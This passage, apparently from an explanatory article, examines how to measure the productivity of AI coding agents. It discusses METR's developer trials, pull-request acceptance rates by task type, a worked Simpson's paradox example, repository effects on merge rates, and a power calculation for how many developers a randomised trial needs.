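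In METR's first trial, a single developer changed the estimate for experienced Cursor users. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told Becker and colleagues about having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including that person moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Microsoft's comparisons of career stages involved far more people, so one unusual engineer could not have changed them this much.

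### How an agent can lead overall and trail on every kind of task

Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents used by OpenAI's researchers did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna et al., 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests by five agents. Projects accepted 82.1% of those that changed documentation and 66.1% of those that added features. That 16-point gap was larger than the typical difference between agents on most kinds of task.

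No agent had the highest acceptance rate for every kind of task. Claude Code ranked first for documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), and Cursor ranked first for bug fixes (80.4%). Codex did consistently well, with rates between 59.6% and 88.6% across nine kinds of task, and its advantage over other agents was statistically significant in several of them.

Overall acceptance rates can be misleading when agents do different mixes of work. In this invented example, agents E and F each submit 100 pull requests.

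| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 68 of 80 accepted (85%) | 18 of 20 accepted (90%) |
| New features | 12 of 20 accepted (60%) | 52 of 80 accepted (65%) |
| Overall | 80 of 100 accepted (80%) | 70 of 100 accepted (70%) |

Agent E's overall acceptance rate is 10 points higher than F's, even though F's rate is 5 points higher on both kinds of task. E leads overall only because most of its work was documentation, which projects accept more often than new features. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. To compare the agents, a team can weight each agent's rate on each kind of task by that task's share of the team's own work. If 90% of the team's tasks are new features and 10% are documentation, the expected acceptance rate is 62.5% for E and 67.5% for F.

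Differences between projects and users can distort a ranking in the same way, as they did in Hua's pooled comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Differences between repositories may explain why Codex had a higher overall merge rate than Claude Code in one study. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined popular Python projects, which had merged 90% of Codex's pull requests (5,451 of 6,057) and 76% of Claude Code's (166 of 219). Under a model that allows some repositories to be more lenient than others, the estimated merge rate in a typical repository was 84.3% for Claude Code and 73.5% for Codex.

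The reversal means that Codex's large lead in the raw figures probably came partly from where people used it. It does not prove that Claude Code was better, because its lead was not statistically significant and the model did not adjust for the kind of task.

An agent's acceptance rate can also vary greatly depending on which pull requests are counted. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted only closed pull requests in popular Python projects and found that 69% of Copilot's had been merged. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Copilot's acceptance rate at 45%.

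### How many developers a trial needs

A randomised trial avoids the problem of different agents getting different work, but it needs enough people. Suppose researchers want to know whether a newer model saves developers time compared with an older one. Each of J developers does *m* tasks with each model, in random order. The precision of the result depends on how much completion times vary between tasks and how much the benefit of the newer model varies between developers:

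variance of the estimated saving = (variance between developers + 2 × variance between tasks / m) / J

Studies of completion times usually analyze the logarithm of the time, so that a 10% saving counts the same on a short task as on a long one. The confidence interval from METR's first trial implies that, even after adjusting for developers' forecasts, times for individual tasks typically varied by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, which is a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Nobody knows how much the benefit of a newer model varies between developers, but suppose its standard deviation is 0.15 on the same scale, or roughly 15%.

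With 16 developers and eight tasks per model, the variance is

(0.15² + 2 × 0.6² / 8) / 16 = 0.0070

which gives a standard error of 0.084. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.235. That corresponds to a time saving of 21%.

| Developers | Tasks per developer with each model | Smallest saving with an 80% chance of detection |
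|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 21% |
| 16 | 32 | 14% |
| 16 | Unlimited | 10% |
| 64 | 8 | 11% |
| 256 | 8 | 6% |

A study with sixteen developers would be large enough to detect a gain like the one in METR's pilot, where people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. It would usually miss a time saving of 5 or 10%, which could still be worth a lot to a company with thousands of engineers. Hua's central estimate was that developers merged 2.4% more pull requests after an upgrade. Detecting a time saving of that size would take about 1,500 developers with eight tasks per model.

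Giving each developer more tasks averages out the differences between tasks but not between developers. Even with unlimited tasks, a trial with 16 developers could not reliably detect a saving much below 10%. The trials in the second and fourth rows of the table have the same total number of tasks, but the one with more developers is more precise. Becker and colleagues based their main confidence interval on variation between tasks, and found somewhat wider intervals when they also allowed for the choice of developers.

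Adding tasks also doesn't make volunteers more typical of developers in general, or bring back people who refuse to work without AI. METR has considered assigning each participant to work either always or never with AI. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but METR expects it to make refusals a bigger problem and the results less precise. Some people are faster than others, and that difference cancels out only if each person works both with and without AI.

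A team that only wants to know about its own members doesn't need to generalise to other developers, so it can drop the first term of the formula. If five people each did 32 tasks with each model, they could usually detect a saving of about 17%. At two hours per task, the average in METR's first trial, that would take each person more than three weeks of full-time work, and a new model might come out before they finished.
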